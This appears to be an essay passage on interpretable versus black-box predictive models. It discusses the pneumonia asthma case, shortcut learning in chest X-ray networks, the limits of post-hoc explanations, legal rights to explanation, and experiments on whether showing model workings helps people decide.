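Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem because they had received the same care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8% of asthmatics die when they go to intensive care and 25% would die at home. The records show only the 8%. A model that predicts 8% therefore does better on the test than one that predicts 25%, even though a doctor deciding whom to send home needs the 25% figure. Adding more test patients would not help, even from another hospital, if it treats asthmatics the same way. The problem is also common outside medicine. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation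 and test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development.

The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. It knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatics, but it had found the problem only because it could read it in a different model, and it did not know what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but had a weight that anyone could see and change.

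Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the same data, with a curve for each fact and grids for ten pairs of facts. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate than the others on this data. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

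Such a term is easy to edit. Suppose a patient's other terms and the starting level add up to −2.0 and asthma contributes −0.3, giving a total of −2.3, or a risk of 9.1%. If doctors delete the asthma term, the risk becomes 11.9%, and if they redraw it at +0.5, the risk becomes 18.2%. A hospital that admits everyone above 10% would send this patient home before either edit and admit them after it. Deleting the term only stops asthma from lowering the predicted risk. To make asthma raise it, doctors have to choose a value by judgement, because the data contain too few untreated asthmatics to estimate one.

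Caruana warns that removing the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem, probably because other columns, such as wheezing, partly reveal who has asthma. A model trained without the asthma column can spread the same pattern across these other columns, where nobody will recognise it. If the column stays in, much of the pattern collects in one term that a person can find and delete.

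The additive model also exposed patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. Caruana and colleagues investigated an oddly shaped curve for heart rate and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. If a hospital's new software recorded a patient's true rate of 80, the model would be making a prediction in a range where it had no training data.

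This is strong evidence that people can find a model's faults by reading it. But the team only inferred, reasonably, from the rules that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, and nobody inspected the network to confirm it. Caruana and colleagues also didn't test whether patients would do better under the edited model. Reading gets harder as models grow. Their second example, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, uses 3,956 facts and more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and didn't try to go through the whole model. A check like that could easily miss a bad term that matters only for patients with a rare disease.

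### The X-ray network and the word "portable"

Chest X-rays have no named variables, such as asthma, to inspect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept images from Indiana as an outside test. The share of images labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

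A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. On Mount Sinai images alone it had 0.805, and on NIH images alone 0.733. The combined figure is higher because a network can do well on the mixture by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained only to recognise the hospital was right about more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources.

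Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which they varied the pneumonia rates but kept the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, new images from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
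| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from familiar hospitals. It did worse on images from Indiana whenever pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia images. Testing a network on outside data can therefore expose this kind of fault without anyone examining how the network works.

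The word "portable" is a harder case. Technicians bring a portable scanner to patients who are too ill to reach the regular machine, and the resulting image may be labelled "PORTABLE". *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by Zech, shows heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that raised or lowered the network's prediction. In several, the label influenced the prediction. One X-ray had a predicted pneumonia risk of 5%, higher than almost any other in the dataset. The suspicious area in the right lung had lowered the prediction, and the lower edges of the image had raised it most.

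Doctors everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, so a network that relies on the label marking a portable scan may also score well when tested at a new hospital. But the doctor already knows that the patient couldn't get out of bed, and ordered the X-ray to find out what is in the lungs.

Rudin cites this case and claims that the problem would never have gone unnoticed if Zech and colleagues had used an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". The second part is roughly what happened, since the heatmaps were post-hoc explanations of a black box and they showed the label. But they didn't show that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from its wards, or that the department's system stored the images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images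 themselves.

It is less clear that a readable network would have done better. The closest candidates are the networks from the previous section that compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes. When one of these, PIP-Net, was tried on medical images, its prototypes made unwanted text in X-rays easy to see, and people could switch off the prototypes they didn't want. This supports Rudin. Yet *PiPViT* (2025) reports that PIP-Net still tends to rely on clinically irrelevant artefacts, so displaying a false cue doesn't stop a network from learning it, and someone still has to look at the prototypes and recognise the problem.

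Many false cues are also hard to recognise. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The cause may be the way each hospital processes or compresses its images. A prototype cut from one of those regions would look like an ordinary piece of lung. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of readable networks, notes that prototypes can also leave it unclear whether a region matters for its colour, texture or shape. Rudin's "never" is therefore too strong, because a readable network would probably have revealed the printed word but might have missed the subtler marks of each hospital.

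### Why explaining a black box is a weaker check

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

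That conclusion goes a little far, since people use many instruments that are right 90% of the time. But when a simple model approximates a neural network, nobody knows where the errors are. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma. The simple model could misrepresent the network's prediction for every one of them and still agree with the network on 95% of patients. Its errors are likely to be concentrated in small, unusual groups, because ignoring such groups keeps the model simple, and these are the groups that matter most in a safety check.

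An explanation can also match a predictor's outputs while using different facts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them even after it allowed for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Suppose a secret score adds points for anyone under 25 and ignores race. A linear model has to fit a straight line to age, which gives too few points to people just under 25. If one racial group has more defendants of that age, the linear model can fit the scores more closely by adding points for that group, which would wrongly suggest that the score uses race.

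This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. A formula that doesn't use race can still disadvantage one group through criminal history, which partly reflects where the police make arrests. But a judge who believes that the formula uses race will look for the wrong problem, and could quickly check that belief if the formula were published.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that mattered to the prediction. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, because such maps tend to highlight edges whichever label they explain. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label. That map looks convincing, but a network that was always wrong could produce the same one.

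Some maps don't even show correctly which parts of an image a network used. In one comparison on chest scans, Grad-CAM, a popular method, suggested that a network had detected lung disease from the heart and chest wall. A more exact method, applied to the same network and scans, showed that it had used the lungs. A hospital that relied on the Grad-CAM map would have rejected the network for a fault it didn't have.

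People also tend to read more into an explanation than it contains. *ExSum* (2022) describes a set of X-rays in which most of the COVID-19 cases came from one hospital, whose name appeared on the images as a watermark. If heatmaps for a few images highlight the watermark, people conclude that the network uses it in every image that has one. They may be right, but each heatmap explains the network's output for only one image.

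Defenders of post-hoc methods can reasonably reply that an explanation doesn't have to be right everywhere to point to a possible fault, because people can then test the black box itself. If a heatmap highlights the word "portable", a researcher can paint over the word and see whether the prediction changes. That test is exact even if the heatmap is poor. Post-hoc methods have also revealed serious faults in practice. CLP, a trade magazine for medical laboratories, describes work at the University of Washington on several networks said to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The researchers found that the networks relied on text markers and the patient's position instead of the important medical signs.

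Readable networks are not clearly better than post-hoc methods at detecting false cues. When researchers planted three kinds of false cue in chest X-rays and compared five post-hoc methods with one readable network, the network tied for first with SHAP, a post-hoc method. No fully readable predictor exists for images, so both approaches offer only a partial check.

In a related test, researchers change the input without using any explanation. University of Twente's *Developing AI that doctors can trust* describes a team's system for detecting hip fractures that was 93% accurate on hospital data. When the team edited fractures out of X-rays and ran the images again, the system still reported a fracture in 25% of them. The test didn't show why, but a radiologist worked out that the system was using signs of age, such as wrinkled skin, because most X-rays of elderly people in the data showed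 fractures.

A post-hoc explanation is much better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. Researchers can test a fault that a heatmap suggests, but they learn little from a heatmap that looks reassuring. Someone who reads all 56 terms of the pneumonia model can at least say that no other term affects the score. This is the real advantage of a readable model, but it holds only when the model is small enough to read in full.

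### When the score is wrong about one person

A person who receives a bad score usually doesn't care whether the predictor works well on average. Rudin reports that people have been wrongly denied parole, and that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS and sometimes determine whether a defendant gets bail.

A COMPAS form has more than 130 entries. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). The three-rule list from the previous section needs only three entries, so about 3% of its forms would contain an error. Rudin assumed the 1% rate rather than measuring it, but even with one error per thousand entries, about 12% of COMPAS forms would contain an error.

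An error in one of 130 entries may barely change the score, while a wrong number of prior offences can reverse the prediction of a three-rule list. A short form has fewer errors, but each one matters more. The person it describes can also check all of it.

Suppose the 45-year-old man scored with RiskSLIM in the previous section applies for parole and discovers that a clerk typed 13 prior arrests instead of three. The mistake adds a point for five or more prior arrests, which raises his predicted risk from 26.9% to 50.0%. He can work this out on paper and show the parole board exactly how much the error changed the prediction.

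If the board uses COMPAS, he can prove that the entry is wrong but not that it made any difference. The board could find out, without revealing the formula, by correcting the entry and running the software again, but he has to persuade someone to do it. He also can't tell which of more than 130 answers to check first, or whether the score counts something unfairly even when all the entries are correct. Rudin calls the random effect of typing errors a kind of procedural unfairness, since two people with identical histories may get different decisions.

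### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2018 Rudin objected that nobody knew whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice partly answered that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

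The court held that the customer had a right to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data to reach the result, so a merely plausible explanation isn't enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which a complex formula alone is not. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. Companies may still use a black box if they can explain its results faithfully and intelligibly. A
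 company could disclose a three-rule list as its explanation, but a
 predictor made of thousands of decision trees would need a separate one even if the trees were published.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in that it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, in areas such as credit, hiring and law enforcement. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation covers how the organisation used a score but little of how the system calculated it, so Article 86 requires even less access to the model than the court's ruling does.

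Under the Act, this right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

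American credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system scored, even if the applicant can't see why they would matter. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

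Under this rule, a lender must accurately report which facts mattered but needs to disclose almost nothing about the calculation. A lender with a points system can comply by listing the facts that lost the applicant the most points. A lender with a black box has to estimate the reasons with a post-hoc method, and any error in the method goes into the letter. Because of such an error, an applicant could spend a year paying off a card that had little to do with the refusal.

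None of these laws requires a readable model. They also don't help the American parole applicant, because they apply only in Europe or to credit decisions.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt". Some writers think this gives people what they need. Anyone with access to the black box can check the explanation by running the model again with the new figure, so it avoids the problem of unfaithful approximations. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't help anyone combine the score with facts the model lacks. The applicant may find it easier to earn more than to owe less, and a single counterfactual doesn't show how much more would be enough. For the parole applicant, "you would have been low risk with fewer arrests"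 would point to the typing error but wouldn't help him argue that the formula itself is unreasonable.

### Trade secrets, gaming and Rudin's mandate

Companies keep formulas secret because they sell them. If a court could download three rules that predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does, it would have little reason to pay for a licence. Rudin accepts that this is a serious obstacle, the only one on her list that she thinks needs a change in policy. She also argues that the harm from secrecy falls on the wrong people. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a complicated score, while the company that sold it loses nothing.

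Her other example is BreezoMeter's air-quality predictor, which Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. It rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't find out why, because the model was secret. She adds that BreezoMeter might never have developed the technology if it had been forced to publish it, which is the main argument for secrecy.

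In C-203/22, the EU court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Review by the authority or court lets an expert check the formula without revealing it to competitors, but the person affected still depends on someone else to read it.

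Another argument for secrecy is that people will game a published formula. Rudin replies that a formula that can be gamed was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people who try to raise it will pay their bills and become better borrowers. This argument works when the score uses facts that affect the outcome, but it is weaker for facts that are only correlated with it, such as the kind of shop where someone uses a credit card, since changing shops doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. The argument is also weak for fraud detection, because a thief who knows the rules can avoid triggering them. Gaming is hardly a concern for parole, since people can't change their age or the number of their past arrests.

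Rudin's main proposal is to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. Developers could receive a lump sum for an interpretable model and then release it publicly, which she thinks would attract universities and charities. She concedes that a ban applied too widely could drive companies out of fields where their work would help people. Her weaker proposal, the reporting duty described in the previous section, avoids some of that risk.

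The mandate would be easiest to apply to predicting re-arrest, where the previous section's evidence shows that short formulas do as well as long ones. It would change little for reading X-rays, where no fully readable model is competitive. For predictors between these extremes, much depends on what "equally accurate" means. A company could point to a lead of 0.01 in AUROC on its own data, and a regulator would have to decide whether that difference matters to patients. The law would also have to specify who must search for a readable alternative and how hard, because a company with a product to sell has a strong incentive not to search hard. Still, the pneumonia case supports the idea behind the mandate, which is that when two models test equally well, the one people can correct is safer.

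### What reading can miss

Reading a model shows how it uses its inputs to predict its target, but may not show that the target is wrong. The three-rule list predicts arrest, which many people will take as a prediction of crime. If the police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, both in their past records and in the outcomes used for training, but the rules will look just as sensible.

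The asthma problem came from the target the model was trained to predict. The records contained deaths under the care patients received, while the doctors needed to know who would be in danger without it. Caruana notes that the unedited model would be right for an insurance company, which wants to know how many patients will die or survive under normal treatment. The same curve is dangerous for deciding who needs care, and a reader can't tell from the graph which use the hospital intends.

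A readable predictor reveals only some of the missing data. A readable formula shows which facts it leaves out, and Caruana and colleagues found the missing values because the curve for heart rate looked strange. But a curve can't show people who never entered the dataset. If a pneumonia model is trained on hospital patients, its data include nobody who died at home before seeing a doctor, yet its curves would still look smooth.

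False patterns that look reasonable are the hardest faults to notice. The team in the 1990s questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted common belief. If the data had made asthma look somewhat more dangerous than it is, they probably wouldn't have questioned the rule. People can also invent a reason for almost any curve. In the additive model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' activity or insurance. The risk jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or because the model is wrong there. They leave both questions open and warn that the shape of a curve can change when developers add or remove other inputs.

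In later slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers in such curves, because human habits and policies almost always cause them. A reader who doesn't know this may accept a jump at 65 or 100 as a fact about ageing without examining it.

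## Whether seeing the workings helps people decide

The developers of the pneumonia model had time to ask doctors about an odd rule and then change it, but a doctor who receives a sepsis alert has only a few minutes to decide whether the score is right. Researchers can test whether seeing a model's workings helps with such decisions by showing some people the workings along with the score and others only the score.

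### More agreement can mean better or worse decisions

Suppose a doctor and a predictor each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The predictor gets 80 right and the doctor, working alone, gets 70 right. They are both right on 60 patients and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the predictor is right 20 times and the doctor 10 times.

Now suppose the doctor sees the predictor's answer before she decides, and changes her mind only in cases where they disagree. Then:

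correct decisions = 70 + switches to a right prediction − switches to a wrong prediction

Every switch, good or bad, also adds one to the number of final answers that match the predictor's.

| How the doctor responds | Switches to a right prediction (of 20) | Switches to a wrong prediction (of 10) | Answers that match the predictor | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the predictor | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
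| Switches half the time | 10 | 5 | 85 | 75 |
| Also accepts five more right predictions | 15 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Instead accepts five more wrong predictions | 10 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Rejects every wrong prediction | 10 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Always follows the predictor | 20 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Switches only when the predictor is right | 20 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Three of these doctors agree with the predictor 90% of the time, but they make 70, 80 and 90 correct decisions. So finding that people agreed more with a predictor after seeing its workings doesn't by itself show whether they decided better.

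This predictor is right more often than the doctor, so on average she would make more correct decisions by following it more often, even if she chose the cases at random. But a hospital could get that gain without explaining the predictor, by telling doctors always to follow its score, which gives 80 correct decisions. To do better than 80, she has to tell the predictor's good answers from its bad ones, and the workings are supposed to help her do that. They might even lead her to reconsider some of the 10 cases in which she and the predictor were both wrong, though nothing prompts her to recheck an answer she already agrees with.

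### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on this question with 3,800 people in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. They also had the help of a linear regression. Its simpler version used two of the facts:

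price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 540-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the formula gives $350,000 + $540,000 − $260,000 = $630,000. A longer version kept these numbers and added weights for the other six facts.

Each of four groups of participants saw either the two-fact or the eight-fact version of the model, with either its weights visible or only a box labelled "model". The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, chose apartments for which both versions then gave the same figure. All four groups therefore received almost identical advice, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

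The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group that had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing its predictions. But people who saw the eight-fact formula were worse at guessing its predictions than people who saw no weights, so showing people a calculation doesn't guarantee that they can use it. The largest gap between two groups' average errors on this task was $129,000, for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million on average.

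The researchers also expected people to follow the visible two-fact formula more closely than the hidden eight-fact one on ordinary apartments, but found no significant difference. They had planned the experiment to detect a difference of $50,000 or more, so they could have missed a smaller one. People who saw the two-fact formula said they were more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that confidence. The difference in confidence wasn't significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

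People would have made smaller errors if they had followed the model more closely. The prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list for the ten ordinary apartments show that the two-fact model missed by about $178,000 on average. Every group with a model missed by more than the model did, but by less than people who had no model. The average errors of the groups with a model differed by at most about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price. Among these groups, people who saw the eight-fact formula strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors.

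### How people handled the model's mistakes

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, so it overvalues small apartments with many bathrooms. One of the two, a one-bedroom with two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model predicted $1.19 million. People with a model valued this apartment less accurately than people without one, and those who could see the weights did worse than those who couldn't. But the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, so the evidence from this apartment is mixed.

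The other apartment was made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted $1.5 million, and people who saw the two-fact formula estimated $1.48 million on average. People who saw either formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who saw neither. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' variance tables imply a difference of about $37,000, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between participants.

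In a second experiment, with 750 new participants, the researchers divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The results were much the same. Judging from the tables, people who saw a formula stayed about $6,700 closer to the prediction of $150,000 for the three-bathroom apartment, a larger share of the price than in the first experiment.

Seeing the model's workings thus made people slightly worse at correcting this mistake. The effect appeared twice, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one imaginary apartment. The finding that seeing the workings didn't help with ordinary apartments has broader support, because it draws on ten real apartments in each experiment and both measures of how far people followed the model.

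Reading the formula did help the researchers. They designed the odd apartments by using the weight on bathrooms to work out where the model would fail, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants could see the same weight, but they were trying to price an apartment, while the researchers were looking for a fault in the model.

### Why a visible formula might hide a mistake

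The third experiment used a different measure of how much people follow advice. Participants valued all twelve apartments before they saw any model, then went through them again with its predictions. The researchers calculated each person's weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. A person who adopts the prediction has a weight of 1. The weight separates people who changed their estimate after seeing the prediction from people who would have given a similar figure anyway.

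With 1,000 new participants, the researchers again found no significant difference between the visible two-fact formula and the hidden eight-fact one. Labeling the hidden model "Human Expert" didn't change how much people followed it. But this time, people who could see the weights corrected the two bad predictions about as well as everyone else.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for why the harm disappeared, one of which is information overload. A display full of numbers may draw people's attention away from the apartment, so they overlook its strange layout. But in the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment before the numbers appeared.

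The other idea is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who knew the two-fact formula could work out that it would give a high price for three bathrooms, so their guess was high. People with a black box guessed lower, because they wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout.

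The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested these ideas using only the two-fact model. The researchers dropped the guessing step, which removed that source of anchoring. For two apartments with three bathrooms, one of them only 350 square feet, half the participants also saw a message in red telling them to take into account the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

As before, among people who got no message, those who saw the weights stayed closer to the bad predictions. So the harm doesn't depend on people writing down a guess of the model's answer. The message led people to correct the predictions more, and among those who received it, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

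This fits the overload account, but a visible formula might also make the model look authoritative, so that people notice the third bathroom and assume the model's prediction must be right anyway. A red message would weaken that effect too, since it tells people that something is wrong with the case. The researchers recorded estimates and confidence, but not where people looked or what they were thinking, so the data can't show whether people missed the problem or noticed it and trusted the model too much.

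### Letting people correct a predictor's concepts

Instead of linear weights, a concept bottleneck model shows people a list of named features that they can correct. The researchers who introduced these models showed that accuracy improves when a computer replaces wrong features with the true ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people make the corrections.

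In one trial, 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise each judged ten photographs of either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The predictor listed signs such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). It classified 88% of its test images correctly, but only seven of the ten in the trial. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

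Seven clinicians made 93 edits in 32 of the 120 judgements. They agreed with the predictor 82% of the time when they made no edits, and with its original answer 66% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing brought clinicians' trust closer to the predictor's accuracy of 70%, and that clinicians who didn't edit trusted it too much.

That conclusion is doubtful. People are more likely to edit when a prediction already looks wrong to them, so they would agree less in those cases even if the sliders had no effect. Agreement of 82% doesn't by itself show overreliance either. If the same photographs are hard for both a clinician and the predictor, the clinician will often make the same mistakes without being influenced by it, as with the doctor's 10 shared errors in the opening example.

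The accuracy figures are more informative, but they show little. Clinicians were right 78.6% of the time when they used the sliders and 78.0% when they didn't. Those who also had heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time, against 75.0% for those without. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Every clinician saw the signs and had the sliders, so the trial can't show whether either was better than the prediction alone.

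A second trial did have such a comparison. 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a predictor that read photographs of the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. One version of the predictor was right 98.9% of the time, and a deliberately weakened version was right 81.3% of the time. The table gives the percentage of players' moves that matched the best move in a standard strategy guide. For people who played without advice, the figure was 74.4%.

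| What people saw | With the accurate predictor | With the weakened predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: people who made no edits | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: people who made edits | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same with heatmaps: people who made no edits | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with heatmaps: people who made edits | 83.4% | 86.6% |

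People who saw the concepts made better moves than people who saw only the suggestion. This is the only clear sign in either trial that seeing some of the workings improved decisions, but the evidence is weak. Each group had about 13 people, and the result barely passed a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which tests only for improvement. A two-tailed test, which also tests for harm, would not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

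Using the sliders made people agree with the predictor more but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Slider users did best with the weakened predictor, which made real mistakes they could correct. However, only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them, and those 23 may have been the more careful players.

Furby and colleagues warn that the rise in agreement can mean overtrust. With the accurate predictor, undertrust was the larger problem. People lost between 8 and 16 percentage points by overruling it, even though it was almost always right. Some probably had their own way of playing and saw no reason to give it up.

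The edits also showed that a predictor can start from the same features of an image as a person and still reach a different conclusion. Corrections usually made the list of features more accurate but often didn't improve the final answer. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits changed the predictor's diagnosis. If a clinician disagrees with a diagnosis of "malignant" and correcting every sign doesn't change it, she learns that the predictor weighs the signs differently from her, but she still has to find out which diagnosis is right. People made many of the edits only to see what would happen, and often moved the slider back afterwards.

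### Accurate information that misleads

People may also respond to the presence of an explanation, whatever it contains. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a predictor that nobody should trust. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, this rule was right for 93.7% of 20,000 past candidates, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for 94.8%.

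The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each, along with the predictor's decisions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the decision and a note on who had built the system. A second group also saw its accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct but didn't reveal the rule.

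People who saw everything agreed with the predictor 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also followed it in 89.3% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 75.3%. Nobody in any group worked out the rule. In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

This trust was unwarranted according to the test Jacovi and Miller proposed, because it rose while the predictor stayed the same. The most misleading display received the highest rating on a satisfaction questionnaire.

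Correll and colleagues never showed anyone the actual rule, so their experiment doesn't count against readable predictors themselves. The rule fits in one sentence, which would have exposed the discrimination at once. Their displays instead had accuracy figures and charts of the inputs, which are closer to what a vendor might supply with a black box. People in the apartment experiments did see the true formula, but it didn't make them follow the model more in ordinary cases, perhaps because two numbers and a subtraction look less impressive than a screen of charts.

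A hospital should therefore be wary when a supplier cites doctors' satisfaction with an explanation screen as evidence that it works. It would be stricter to judge the screen by the decisions it makes possible, as Orgad and colleagues want. But the extra charts in the bar exam study changed people's decisions, so a hospital would also have to check whether the new decisions were better.

### When the workings can be checked quickly

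Researchers who defend explanations reply that many experiments test the wrong kind. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, and separately Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, have argued that an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even if solving it would take half an hour.

Seeing a model's workings matters more when time is short. Suppose a doctor would need five minutes to assess each of 100 alerts independently, or more than eight hours in total. She will accept or ignore many of the scores without checking them. If a display of the model's workings let her confirm or reject each score in 30 seconds, she could check all 100 in 50 minutes.

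This argument helps explain the mixed results. The apartment formula let people check the model's arithmetic, which was never in doubt. They needed to know whether a third bathroom adds $350,000 to the price of a tiny apartment, and judging that took as much thought about apartments as they would have needed without the formula. In blackjack, a player who reads that the hand totals 16 can check this by glancing at the cards. If the predictor has misread a card, the player can quickly see that its advice is suspect. This may be why the concepts seemed to help there.

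Some checks on a sepsis score are easy, too. A doctor can quickly see that the software used a blood pressure reading from a loose cuff, or counted an antibiotic she ordered for something else. She can't so easily check whether low blood pressure means sepsis in this patient, because that is the diagnosis she is trying to make. A display that lists the inputs might therefore help her catch bad data but do little to help her spot a wrong conclusion drawn from accurate data.

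### Judging first, and other ways to present a score

Another reply is that people should commit to their own judgement before they see the predictor's. The third apartment experiment supports this, because seeing the formula did no harm to people who had already valued the apartments. In the example of the 100 patients, a doctor who writes down her answer first also learns which 30 cases she and the predictor disagree on. She can save her time for those, because they are the cases where her choice between the two answers matters.

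The evidence for this is indirect. The third experiment also dropped the guessing step and cut the practice apartments from ten to three, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to judge first or afterwards. Finding no difference between groups doesn't prove that there was none. In practice, doctors would have to record a judgement for every alert, and some might then stick to their first answer even when the score was right.

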